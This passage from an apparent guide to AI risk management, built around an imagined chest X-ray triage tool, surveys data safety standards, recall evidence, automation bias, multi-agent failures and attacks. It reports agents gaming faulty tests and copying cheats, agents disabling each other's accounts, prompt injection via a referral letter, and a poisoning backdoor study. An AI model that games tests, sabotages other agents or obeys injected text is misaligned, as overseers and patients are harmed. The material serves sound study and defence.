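The car standard ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify any part of the input space in which the system does not meet its requirements, and to report it to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the standard to a detector of road signs. One requirement is that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. If fog was rare, the detector could meet that average and still miss the sign in every foggy frame, which the developers would then have to report. For the X-ray tool, the same rule would mean telling the hospital about scanner B, so that radiologists could read its images without waiting for the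 tool to rank them.

### Dataset safety analysis in ISO/PAS 8800

Dataset safety analysis applies the methods of hazard analysis to the data themselves. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), its purpose in ISO/PAS 8800, which covers road vehicles, is to find insufficiencies in a dataset that could affect safety, establish which properties the data need, and propose countermeasures. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's cross-industry *Data Safety Guidance* recommends treating data as a "first-class citizen" in safety analysis, alongside software and hardware.

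Under ISO/PAS 8800, a dataset has a life cycle much like that of software. The team writes requirements for the data, designs the dataset, collects and labels the data, verifies the dataset against the requirements, validates that it suits the intended use, and maintains it after release. The standard recommends a safety analysis of the requirements, design and implementation, so the team can find gaps before paying for labels.

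Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties from the standard that the team can turn into requirements. The problems in this table are examples for the X-ray tool:

| Property | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labellers mark the edge of the trapped air imprecisely |
| Completeness | The set contains no small collapsed lungs from scanner B |
| Correctness | Simulated collapsed lungs look unlike real ones |
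| Independence | One patient's images are in both the training and test sets |
| Integrity | An export program crops the top of the lungs |
| Representativeness | Scanner B supplies 2% of the images but 10% of the patients |
| Temporality | The letters date from before the hospital changed its referral form |
| Traceability | Nobody knows which hospital supplied a batch of images |
| Verifiability | The provider has kept the labels but not the evidence for them |

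The team can find these problems with methods it already knows. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend HAZOP and STPA mainly for the requirements and design of a dataset, and fault trees and FMEA for its design and implementation. For example, the team might apply the HAZOP guide word "less" to "images from scanner B". It would find that the model could miss collapsed lungs on that scanner, and require at least 300 such cases, with each patient in only one set. An FMEA of the labelling process could then reveal that the search ignores the word "no".

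A data requirement can easily be precise but not very useful. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example that requires at least 10,000 images, all labelled. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 labelled would fail, so the requirement is a sensible check for unfinished work, but 10,000 labelled pictures of the same street would pass. They also ask reviewers to confirm that the number is statistically adequate for the conditions in which the car will drive, and this review matters more than the count.

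They also compared the documentation of well-known driving datasets with the nine properties. The documentation for four datasets recorded on real roads gave no explicit evidence of representativeness, and for three of them it gave no evidence of independence. The comparison covers only what the creators documented, so it doesn't prove that the data are bad. A provider that uses a public dataset should still expect to do this part of the analysis itself.

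### The hazard table in ISO/TS 24971-2

For medical devices, the closest counterpart is ISO/TS 24971-2:2026, the guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. Its Annex B contains a table of hazards that a manufacturer can compare with its own. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a testing and certification organisation, considers the table the most practically valuable part of the document. Its 15 rows cover data quality, overfitting, bias, data storage, overtrust, problems with the algorithm or model, functionality and diagnostic information. Each row leads from a hazard to possible controls. For scanner B, an entry in the same format could look like this:

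| Column | Entry for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A rank too low for the patient's condition |
| Sequence of events | The training set has few images from scanner B; the model scores a collapsed lung on that scanner too low |
| Hazardous situation | The patient waits with a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed |
| Harm | Injury or death from delayed treatment |
| Possible controls | Collect more images from scanner B; set a separate detection target for each scanner; send scanner B's images straight to a radiologist until the tool meets it |

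ISO's draft defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". A system that consistently treats images from one scanner differently from those of another is therefore biased, even if the patients on each scanner are alike.

NSF's main criticism is that the document names risks but rarely explains how to measure them. It mentions sample size, label reliability and thresholds for detecting drift, but doesn't discuss any of them in detail. NSF concedes that this may be appropriate for such a document. No single threshold could suit both an X-ray queue and an insulin pump, but worked examples of how to derive one would have helped.

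A provider can derive a drift threshold from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose the provider of the X-ray tool will accept at most 60 missed patients a year. According to the formula above, the tool reaches that number when b is 15%, so the provider should set its alarm at or below that share. Counting correctly flagged patients would reveal the drift much more slowly. If half of the patients moved to scanner B, the weekly count would fall from about 18 to about 17, but chance alone commonly moves it by four in either direction, so the drop would take roughly seven months to stand out clearly.

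Label reliability needs similar care. Two people who each labelled a random 1% of the images as collapsed lungs would still agree on 98% of all images, because nearly every label would be "normal". A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

The two random labellers would score 0. Two radiologists who agreed on 99.5% of the images would score (0.995 − 0.98) ÷ (1 − 0.98) = 0.75, well below the perfect score of 1.

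The document's exclusion of large language models and generative AI is harder to defend. NSF calls it self-contradictory because these models learn from training data and so fit the document's own definition of machine learning. The boundary is especially unclear when a language model only sorts inputs into fixed categories, much as the X-ray tool's language model does with referral letters. NSF expects manufacturers to decide which models are excluded and justify the decision in their risk files. The provider of the X-ray tool could sensibly use the table for its image model while stating that the guidance does not formally apply to the whole tool. It would write its own rows for the language model, including one for outdated guidelines.

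### Evidence from safety reports and recalls

Manufacturers in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A set of 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 covers 25 devices that use machine learning. In 218 of them (82%), the main problem was getting data into the device.

But in 203 of those 218 cases the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical trouble such as a broken part or a scan that stopped midway. Most of these are functional failures under the four classes. A single model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports. Only 15 reports, or 6%, describe faulty data, such as an image with a portion cut off. Another 28 concern problems inside the device, mainly wrong results from its algorithms, and some of those could stem from poor training data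 that the person reporting could not see. Most of the remaining reports concern use of the device, and these 18 cases were about four times as likely to involve harm to a patient.

Data-induced failures are also hard to identify in recall records, because the FDA's list of causes has entries for storage, packaging and employee error but none for training data. A manufacturer that recalled a device because of mislabelled training data would have to choose another heading, perhaps software design. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the recorded causes of 162 recalls of AI devices. Software design was the most common, with 68 (42%), and manufacturers were still investigating 37.

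In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of them. Manufacturers began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, which suggests that many problems were present at release rather than caused by slow drift. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

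*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis, found a weaker link between missing clinical evidence and recalls. It followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 1.4 times that of devices with a study, but the plausible range ran from 0.8 to 3.5. Devices that combined software with hardware had more than four times the recall rate of software alone. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for that difference, so hardware may explain part of their result. Neither analysis shows how many recalls better data would have prevented.

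The reports often lack the information needed to identify a data problem. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), reviewers judged 108 of 429 reports to be potentially related to AI, and could not tell for another 148. Babic and colleagues point out that drift, covariate shift and poor performance in one group of patients do not fit the FDA's usual idea of a malfunction. None of the 943 reports they studied gave the location of the event, so nobody could use them to check whether hospitals with a particular scanner had more misses. The provider of the X-ray tool can avoid this gap in its own records by noting the hospital, scanner and software version for every missed case.

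## Interaction-induced failure

An interaction-induced failure occurs when parts that each behave acceptably on their own fail in combination. A radiologist may read X-rays well alone, and an AI tool may meet its target in testing, but together they can miss more collapsed lungs than expected.

Such failures occur in three places:

- Between the system and its user: people rely on the output too much, ignore its warnings, or use it for something the provider never tested.
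- Between the system and the workflow: information gets lost in a handover, alarms outnumber the staff's chances to check them, or nobody knows who may overrule the tool.
- Between AI systems: one system passes a mistake to the next, several systems drive each other to extremes, or one copies another's bad behaviour.

If someone sets out to defeat the system, the case belongs under adversarial misuse instead.

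### Why a human reviewer is not an independent safeguard

Providers like to list "a radiologist reads every image" as a risk control. Its value depends on the radiologist's catch rate, meaning the share of the tool's misses that the radiologist finds while using the tool:

share missed by both = tool's miss rate × (1 − catch rate)

The X-ray tool misses 5% of collapsed lungs. If radiologists catch 80% of those misses, 1% of collapsed lungs go undetected. If reliance on the tool cuts the catch rate to 40%, 3% go undetected. That is 30 missed patients a year instead of 10, although the tool is the same and a radiologist still reads every image.

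An analyst can easily use the wrong catch rate. Suppose radiologists working without the tool find 95% of all collapsed lungs:

| Which catch rate the analyst uses | Catch rate | Missed by both | Patients a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All collapsed lungs, read without the tool | 95% | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| Only those the tool misses, read without the tool | 80% | 1% | 10 |
| Only those the tool misses, read with the tool | 40% | 3% | 30 |

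The catch rate falls from 95% to 80% because thin rims of air are hard for both the model and the radiologist to see, and then to 40% because the radiologist relies on the model. Only the last row describes the hospital. An analyst who used the first row would underestimate the number of missed patients by a factor of twelve.

Radiologists seem to make a similar mistake when they combine the evidence themselves. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists treat their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent. A radiologist who finds nothing on an image and sees a low rank from the AI may count these as two separate opinions, though both come largely from the same image.

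The fall from 80% to 40% is invented, but breast screening readers have shown a similar one. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpret 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. At these rates, readers would fail to catch about 15 of the X-ray tool's 50 misses if they didn't rely on the tool, and about 30 if they did.

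The readers handled false alarms much better. Of the 14 cases that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, they correctly dismissed 39% with AI and 21% without it. Eye tracking showed that they looked at fewer points per second on the cancers the AI had missed. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the AI marked nothing. This is a concern for triage tools, because a low rank works much like the absence of a mark.

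The study was small, and every reader saw the AI version second. Nearly a quarter of the cases were cancers that the AI had missed, far more than in ordinary screening, and the readers had little experience with AI. Long experience with a reliable tool might make them even less watchful. Hall quotes an editorial warning that even experienced radiologists might overlook a drop in the AI's performance after a software update.

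### Trials of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

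Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The gap remained even though the physicians had taken a course and were free to ignore the AI. Because no group worked without AI, the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice on the same three cases.

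*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy. It randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. Half of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. The group shown the extra information scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. A provider could copy the traffic light but should expect it to help less in practice, because a model can probably spot an error planted by a researcher more easily than one it would have made itself.

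Wrong AI advice can also be more persuasive when it cites sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

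Those numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those already inclined to agree may have judged generously. Still, the provider of the X-ray tool should be wary of adding a written reason to each rank, because a reason such as "The letter mentions no acute symptoms" could make a wrong rank look well founded.

Estimates of how often people follow wrong advice vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists abandoned correct judgements for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), a total that includes assessments where the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, gives separate results for wrong advice. Inexperienced radiologists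 rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better but still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, and its first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust.

People can also rely on AI too little. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and on average did no better with them than without. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which the researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who received the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, although a few copied mistakes would hardly show up in such a comparison.

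Because the results vary so much, the provider can't take a catch rate from the literature. It could measure one by placing 50 old X-rays known to show collapsed lungs at low ranks in a realistic queue. Radiologists would find about 40 if the catch rate were 80% and about 20 if it were 40%, and chance would typically shift either number by only about three.

### Handovers, alarms and authority

A tool can also fail to fit the work around it, even if its users are careful. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* describes LungIMPACT, a trial of an AI tool that moves abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the queue. At five British hospital trusts, the researchers switched the prioritisation on or off at random each day, across 93,326 X-rays. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. When patients wait that long for a scan, reading the X-ray a little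 sooner probably makes little difference. This failure did no harm in itself, but a hospital that had cut other measures because it expected faster diagnosis could have harmed its patients.

Alarms take time even when they are correct. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers needed a median of 25 seconds for a case without AI marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers advise vendors to reduce the number of cancers the AI misses, since readers may dismiss false marks, but to do so without adding marks. Vendors can't do both by lowering an existing model's threshold.

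Suppose the X-ray tool flags the 950 collapsed lungs and another 4,950 X-rays a year that show nothing urgent. Lowering the threshold catches 20 more collapsed lungs but doubles the false flags. That is almost 250 more false flags for each additional collapsed lung, and the share of these flags that are collapsed lungs falls from 16% to 9%. If radiologists respond by checking flagged images less promptly, the delays could harm more patients than the 20 who benefit from the lower threshold.

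**Handovers** can change the meaning of a message. An evening radiologist correctly tells the night radiologist that the urgent list is empty. The night radiologist takes this to mean that no patient is in danger and goes on a break. The hospital could also hand all low-ranked images to trainees because they seem the easiest. All 50 of the tool's misses are among these images, so the least experienced readers would become the last safeguard for some of the hardest cases.

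**Unclear authority** can leave each person waiting for someone else to act. Suppose a radiographer taking an X-ray notices that the patient is struggling to breathe, but believes only a radiologist may change the image's rank. The radiologist assumes a radiographer would call about any patient in trouble. The provider can give both of them a button that moves the image to the top of the list, and the hospital can tell them they may use it.

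### Cascades and feedback loops between AI systems

Agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that interaction can make a known failure more or less common, and can also create failures that no single agent has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises deployers to test agents together even if each has passed its own evaluation.

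In a cascade, one agent's small mistake becomes the next agent's input. Suppose the provider divides the X-ray tool's work among three agents. The first summarises the referral letter and leaves out the word "sudden". The second reads the summary and marks the breathlessness as routine. The third books a follow-up scan for next week. The second and third agents have handled their input correctly. Pan and colleagues recommend passing on extracts from the source along with any summary. They also recommend checking each important action against the original authorisation, because handoffs can distort permissions too.

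Feedback loops arise when agents respond to conditions that they are creating. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. They sent requests up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Agents booking scans for different wards could create a similar loop by marking every request as urgent.

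Similarity between agents makes this worse. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model independently chose the same name for their branch of a shared software project. If one agent makes a bad decision, many others may make it at the same time, so a team can't assume that mistakes will average out.

Agents with incompatible instructions can also end up in conflict. Anthropic told three agents each to translate the same program into a different language, without telling them about each other. They assumed sabotage, disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts to kill each other's processes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Each instruction was reasonable, so reviewing them one at a time would not have revealed the hazard.

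Whether anyone can stop such a failure depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) distinguishes systems under one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A hospital can shut down all its own agents, but if agents from other hospitals compete for the same scanner, it needs an agreement with those hospitals before it can stop theirs.

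### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents can also copy each other's bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, each with its design and predictions fixed before it began. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade them to bypass tests. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned whatever the faulty test expected.

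Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which the software automatically labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted. The main comparisons are:

| Situation | Cheated | Comparison group | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record shows an accepted cheat | 94% | The record shows only honest work | 4% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | New problem, after an empty record | 32% |
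| A neighbour cheats in a network of 256 agents | 44% | No neighbour cheats | 2% |

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Adding a line to the record that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the cheat had no label, with only 20% of agents cheating, but 82% still cheated when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record.

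Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. One sentence in the instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents also learned a working method from the cheat, which may be why many copied it even after a rejection.

The results do not apply equally to all models or tasks. Fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages are not estimates for agents in a hospital.

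When the first agent games a test, that is a functional failure, but the spread of gaming to agents that would otherwise have followed the rule is interaction-induced. A provider that tests agents only in isolation would miss this spread. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting warnings reach the team before then. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but these experiments did not test that.

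### Viewing one interaction through several lenses

STPA can find some of these hazards by examining control actions. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* describes a method that concentrates on the points where people and machines exchange information. It has five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes.
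2. Mark every arrow that crosses from one lane to the other.
3. Apply general lists of failure modes, the "lenses", to each crossing.
4. Rewrite the general failures in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Besides comparing the user's intent with the designer's, the team applies a machine behaviour lens, which consists of six questions. Here they are for the moment when a radiologist sees a rank:

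| Question | Possible failure in the X-ray tool |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often is the output acceptable? | Radiologists know the 95% average but not the lower rate for small collapsed lungs |
| Bias: do the wrong outputs follow a pattern? | Most errors concern one scanner, but radiologists trust both equally |
| Variability: does the same input give the same output? | The rank changes when the tool reads the letter again, so radiologists stop believing it |
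| Stability: can a small change in input have a large effect? | A score just below the threshold sends the image far down the queue |
| Uncertainty: does the output convey confidence? | A near miss looks the same as a clearly normal image |
| Robustness: what happens at the edge of the intended use? | The tool ranks a child's X-ray without a warning, although the provider tested it only on adults |

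The paper uses the example of an imaginary AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. In one failure, the controller can't understand the recommendation in time. The paper traces this failure forward to two dangers: the controller may learn to ignore the AI, or may follow it without understanding it. It also traces the failure back to two possible causes, unusual data and a landing order that changes with every small update. The remedies for these causes and dangers range from a warning when conditions are unusual to watching for controllers who accept suspiciously many recommendations.

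The method takes few resources and can start before anyone has built the system. However, its only evidence is one imaginary example, which isn't enough to establish that it finds more hazards than STPA or HAZOP. It also examines only the crossings that the team has drawn, and it has no fixed procedure for tracing failures.

### Is it the user's fault?

A provider might object that most of these failures are user errors. The instructions tell radiologists to read every image with care, so the hospital that employs them should, as the deployer, be responsible for a hasty reading. The objection is partly right. The provider can't hire more radiologists or stop a manager from giving low-ranked images to trainees, and Article 9 doesn't make the provider responsible for risks it can't reasonably reduce.

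In law, misuse is reasonably foreseeable if the behaviour is predictable, whether or not it is blameworthy. A ward doctor who treats a low rank as an all-clear makes a predictable mistake. After experiments like those of Taib and colleagues, a provider could hardly argue that over-reliance was unforeseeable. Some uses will be too strange to predict, but once a hospital reports one, it becomes a known risk that the provider has to evaluate.

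Much over-reliance occurs during intended use rather than misuse. A radiologist who reads images in the order an AI tool ranks them, and pays less attention to those near the bottom, is using the tool for its intended purpose, so the provider must consider the risk as part of normal use. Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name and requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it.

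A warning in the manual is unlikely to be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the problem, but it did not remove it. Design changes, such as a maximum wait for every image, work even when the radiologist is tired.

Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose that hospitals review each incident without blaming either the AI or the clinician. Hospitals would trace where the risk entered, then record the trigger, the mechanism, the effect on care, and a corrective action with a person or team responsible for it. In one example, a bystander's reassurance leads an AI to underestimate how urgently a patient needs care. The corrective action is to test the AI against such reassurance and add rules for escalation. Two reviewers agreed on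 all 20 classifications of five illustrative cases, but five cases are too few to show that hospitals would agree on messy real ones.

A hazard log can divide responsibility in the same way. For the overlooked collapsed lung, the provider would be responsible for the maximum wait and for measuring the catch rate, and the hospital would be responsible for staffing and the rule on who reads low-ranked images. The provider has to tell the hospital which of these controls its risk estimate depends on, because otherwise the hospital could remove one to save money.

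## Adversarial misuse

Adversarial misuse occurs when someone deliberately attacks an AI system or uses it to do harm. An attacker interferes with the system's data, model or inputs so that it no longer does what the provider intended. In harmful use, the system works as intended, but someone uses it to hurt others.

A doctor attacks the X-ray tool by adding a sentence to a referral letter to make the language model move a patient's X-ray up the queue. A hospital employee makes harmful use of the tool by looking through the urgent list to find out what is wrong with a neighbour.

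The provider can make the tool better at ignoring instructions in letters. That would not stop the employee, because the tool is correctly showing the list to someone with access to it. The hospital would have to limit which patients each employee can look up, and check the record of searches.

A tool that only sorts X-rays offers few opportunities for misuse, but the company that supplies its language model has many more to consider, because people could use the same model to write fraudulent emails or break into computer networks.

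### Kinds of attack

The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, defines the main kinds of attack in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The examples here are for the X-ray tool:

| Attack | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The attacker manipulates data that the model learns from or looks up in use | Someone plants wrongly labelled X-rays in a public collection |
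| Model poisoning | The attacker manipulates the model or a ready-made part of it | The provider downloads an image model with a hidden behaviour |
| Model evasion | The attacker crafts an input that the model gets wrong | Someone alters an X-ray slightly so that it gets a low score |
| Indirect prompt injection | The attacker puts instructions in material that the system will read later | The doctor adds a sentence to the referral letter |
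| Confidentiality attack | The attacker extracts private information from the system | Someone reconstructs patient data from the model's answers |

Reasonably foreseeable misuse can be intentional under prEN 18228, so a provider can't ignore a hazard just because the user would be acting in bad faith. Another note in that draft, which iTeh Standards reproduces, extends foreseeable behaviour to all types of relevant users.

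The legal term still doesn't fit every attack, because it refers to a *use* of the system. The employee who looks up a neighbour is using the tool, but a stranger who plants bad images in a public collection may never have seen the tool. The doctor is a borderline case, because the letter goes into the tool but someone else operates it. The provider has to deal with all three anyway. Article 15(5) of the AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance.

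### How a threat differs from a hazard

Khlaaf explains that in security, a threat is an undesirable event that can affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The doctor's sentence threatens the integrity of the ranking. The hazard is still a rank too low for the patient's condition, but it now endangers a different patient, whom the false urgent rank has pushed down the queue.

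Some threats lead to no hazard. If a competitor copies the image model, the provider loses money but no patient is worse off. Many hazards, such as a rim of air too thin for the model to detect, exist without any threat.

Khlaaf notes that a threat can count as a type of hazard. In a hazard log, it is more practical to enter the threat as a cause, because an accidental fault can lead to the same hazard and the same control may work for both. For example, a maximum wait protects a patient whose image is pushed down the queue, whether by an attacker or a software bug.

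The security team may also be scoring a different kind of risk. The draft prEN 18282 includes the product-safety definition of risk, but it separately defines cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident affecting the AI system. A note refers to harm to an organisation. A security team could therefore give the stolen model a high score and the doctor's sentence a low one, so the provider can't copy the team's scores straight into the hazard log.

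### Using security methods in a safety analysis

Threat modelling is the systematic study of who might attack a system, what they want, where they could get in and what would happen next. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe it as risk modelling in which the path to harm usually includes an adversary who intends it. Khlaaf recommends doing threat modelling as part of a larger safety assessment, because on its own it is designed to protect the system rather than the people around it.

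For the X-ray tool, the security team would find that anyone who writes a referral letter can feed text to the language model. The safety team would work out how a false urgent rank affects other patients. Together they might decide that the language model should only extract symptoms, and that ordinary software should calculate the rank. An instruction hidden in a doctor's letter would then have much less effect. But the doctor could still write "sudden severe breathlessness" about a patient with a mild cough, and no filter for hidden instructions would catch that. The hospital could instead look for doctors whose urgent letters rarely match what the radiologists find.

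Khlaaf is sceptical of common security scores, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. They rate individual vulnerabilities instead of threats to the whole design, and the results are subjective.

The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, offers a more useful starting point. It asks how feasible an attack is, and one of its methods considers five factors. Here they are for two attacks on the X-ray tool:

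| Factor | Instruction in a referral letter | Bad images in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Hours | Months |
| Expertise | None beyond writing a letter | Machine learning |
| Knowledge of the system | That a language model reads the letters | Which image collections the provider uses |
| Window of opportunity | Every referral | Only before the provider next trains the model |
| Equipment | A word processor | A computer and many suitable images |
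| Feasibility | High | Low |

A high rating means the attack is easy, not that it is frequent. The five factors leave out what the attacker would gain, and many easy attacks never happen because nobody has a reason to carry them out.

STPA-Sec extends STPA to deliberate attacks. The team uses the same control structure and unsafe control actions, but also considers how someone could cause each action on purpose. In the earlier STPA example, the team decided that the X-ray tool must keep an urgent rank until a radiologist signs the report. A team using STPA-Sec would also consider that an intruder could sign the report with a radiologist's stolen password, so the hospital needs a stronger check of who is signing.

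These methods show how an attack could lead to harm but don't estimate how likely it is. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, point out that purely quantitative methods have the opposite weakness, because they treat everything between the threat and the loss as a black box. Their framework combines the two approaches. It multiplies five factors, including the frequency of the threat and the severity of the outcome, and divides by the effectiveness of the controls. Effectiveness is the probability of catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them, so a control that halves the probability scores 2. This ratio is a clear way to compare controls, but the final risk scores have no unit of harm. A simulated warehouse robot gets a residual risk of 2,563,283, and the researchers advise using such numbers only for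 comparison.

### The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282

The draft prEN 18282 is meant to help providers meet Article 15(5). National bodies received it for comment on 7 May 2026, the same day as prEN 18228, and its catalogue entry lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. Under the draft, the provider identifies the AI system's vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks, then feeds them into the overall risk management process instead of setting up a second risk management system.

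The draft lists five kinds of measure against each main kind of attack. Against the instruction in the referral letter, they might be:

- **Prevent:** the language model can only extract symptoms and can't set the rank.
- **Detect:** the tool flags letters that contain text addressed to software.
- **Respond:** a person ranks any flagged letter.
- **Resolve:** the provider fixes the weakness and ranks the affected images again.
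- **Control:** the tool limits how far a letter alone can raise an image.

"Control" here means limiting the consequences of an attack. The term is broader in the rest of a hazard analysis, where all five measures count as risk controls.

The draft also has a section on what testers should assume the attacker knows. An outsider might have to guess how the tool processes letters, but a former employee could know its exact instructions, so a test that simulates only an outsider would make the tool look safer than it is.

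CEN-CENELEC acknowledge in their draft standard that no provider can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft leaves ordinary IT security, such as passwords and network protection, to other standards. Because it focuses on unauthorised third parties, it does little to address misuse by authorised people, such as an employee who looks up a neighbour. The provider therefore has to cover such misuse in its general risk analysis.

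### Clean data can make poisoning worse

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data to a poisoned dataset increased the damage, so a provider may be wrong to assume that a few poisoned examples do little harm in a large, clean dataset. They instructed a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German.

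When 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users were added to its training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. It had learned a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Training for longer on the original lists did not have this effect.

This is probably because the clean lists provide a contrast. If every example includes both the number task and the name Michael, the model can't tell which goes with German. Once it sees the same task without Michael or any German, the name becomes the better explanation. The effect also occurred in a simple image classifier. After training mostly on mislabelled images with a trigger, the classifier made the attacker's intended mistake on 9.8% of new images with the trigger. Adding correctly labelled images without the trigger raised this to 60.5%.

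The researchers worked with small models. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and it required a minimum number of poisoned examples. Still, the provider of the X-ray tool shouldn't argue that a public collection is harmless because it supplies only 1% of the images. It also can't rely on testing each supplier's images separately, since a batch that does nothing alone may cause a backdoor when combined with others. Testing the finished model is better but may also miss the backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger, so the provider still needs to know where its data come from.

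### Why past attacks are a poor guide

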